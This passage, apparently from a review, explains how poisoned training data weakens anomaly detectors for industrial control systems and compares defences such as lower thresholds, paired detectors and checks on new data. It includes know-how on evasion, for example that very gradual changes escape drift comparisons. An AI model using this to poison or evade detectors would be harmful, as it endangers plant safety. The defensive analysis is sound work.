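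PCA's good result may not hold against a deliberate attacker. Ozbek and colleagues cite research on computer networks in which poisoning distorted PCA-based detectors.

The two neural networks fell in between. The long short-term memory autoencoder's result is the least certain, because it used windows of 30 time steps and a different data split. The attack records added to its training data came from the whole attack recording, including its test period, so some of the loss may be due to this overlap.

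### Protecting the records and the retraining

Ozbek and colleagues recommend controls on the integrity of training data but did not test any. Based on the errors they describe, engineers could start by comparing the training period with the plant's incident log, checking that the clocks agree, leaving a margin around each known incident and keeping a protected copy of the approved data. These steps would not remove an unnoticed attack from the training data, but they should catch many accidental mistakes.

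After each contaminated training run, Ozbek and colleagues chose a new threshold using clean validation data with labelled attacks. Plants may not have such data. If the same mistake had contaminated the validation data, the threshold might have been wrong as well, so Ozbek and colleagues acknowledge that their results may be optimistic. A small, carefully checked calibration set, stored separately from the routine archive, would therefore be worth having.

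Kravchik and colleagues did test three protections against deliberate poisoning:

| Protection | Effect on poisoning | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lower alarm threshold | More altered data needed; some attacks no longer succeeded | No false alarms on SWaT down to a quarter of the default threshold |
| Longer input sequences | Usually more altered data needed | F1 on SWaT fell from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831 |
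| Two detectors with different sequence lengths | 62 altered samples needed, compared with 8 and 5 for each detector alone | Two models to run and maintain |

The figures for the pair of detectors come from artificial signals and the largest manipulation tested on the pair. They are promising because an attacker has to mislead both models at once, but a real plant would also have to handle false alarms from both. Adversarial training, which helped some of the grid detectors, defends against altered readings but would not clean up altered training data.

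Engineers can also check new data before retraining a detector. Kravchik and Shabtai measured how much each SWaT sensor's distribution differed between two periods and dropped the sensors that had changed too much. They did this to avoid false alarms, but an engineer could use the same comparison to choose which sensors to inspect before approving new training data. It would be less useful against someone who changes a reading very gradually, especially if the engineer always compares the new data with the most recent set. Comparing them with an old, trusted set would make a slow shift easier to see, but the engineer would also have to look into more changes caused by harmless ageing.

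A plant could also test the retrained detector on clean data that includes attacks before putting it into service. This test would clearly show the nearest-neighbour detector's fall from 0.85 to 0.34. The poisoned detector would pass a check for false alarms alone, because Kravchik and colleagues' attacker aimed to hide one specific attack while leaving the detector's behaviour on normal data unchanged.
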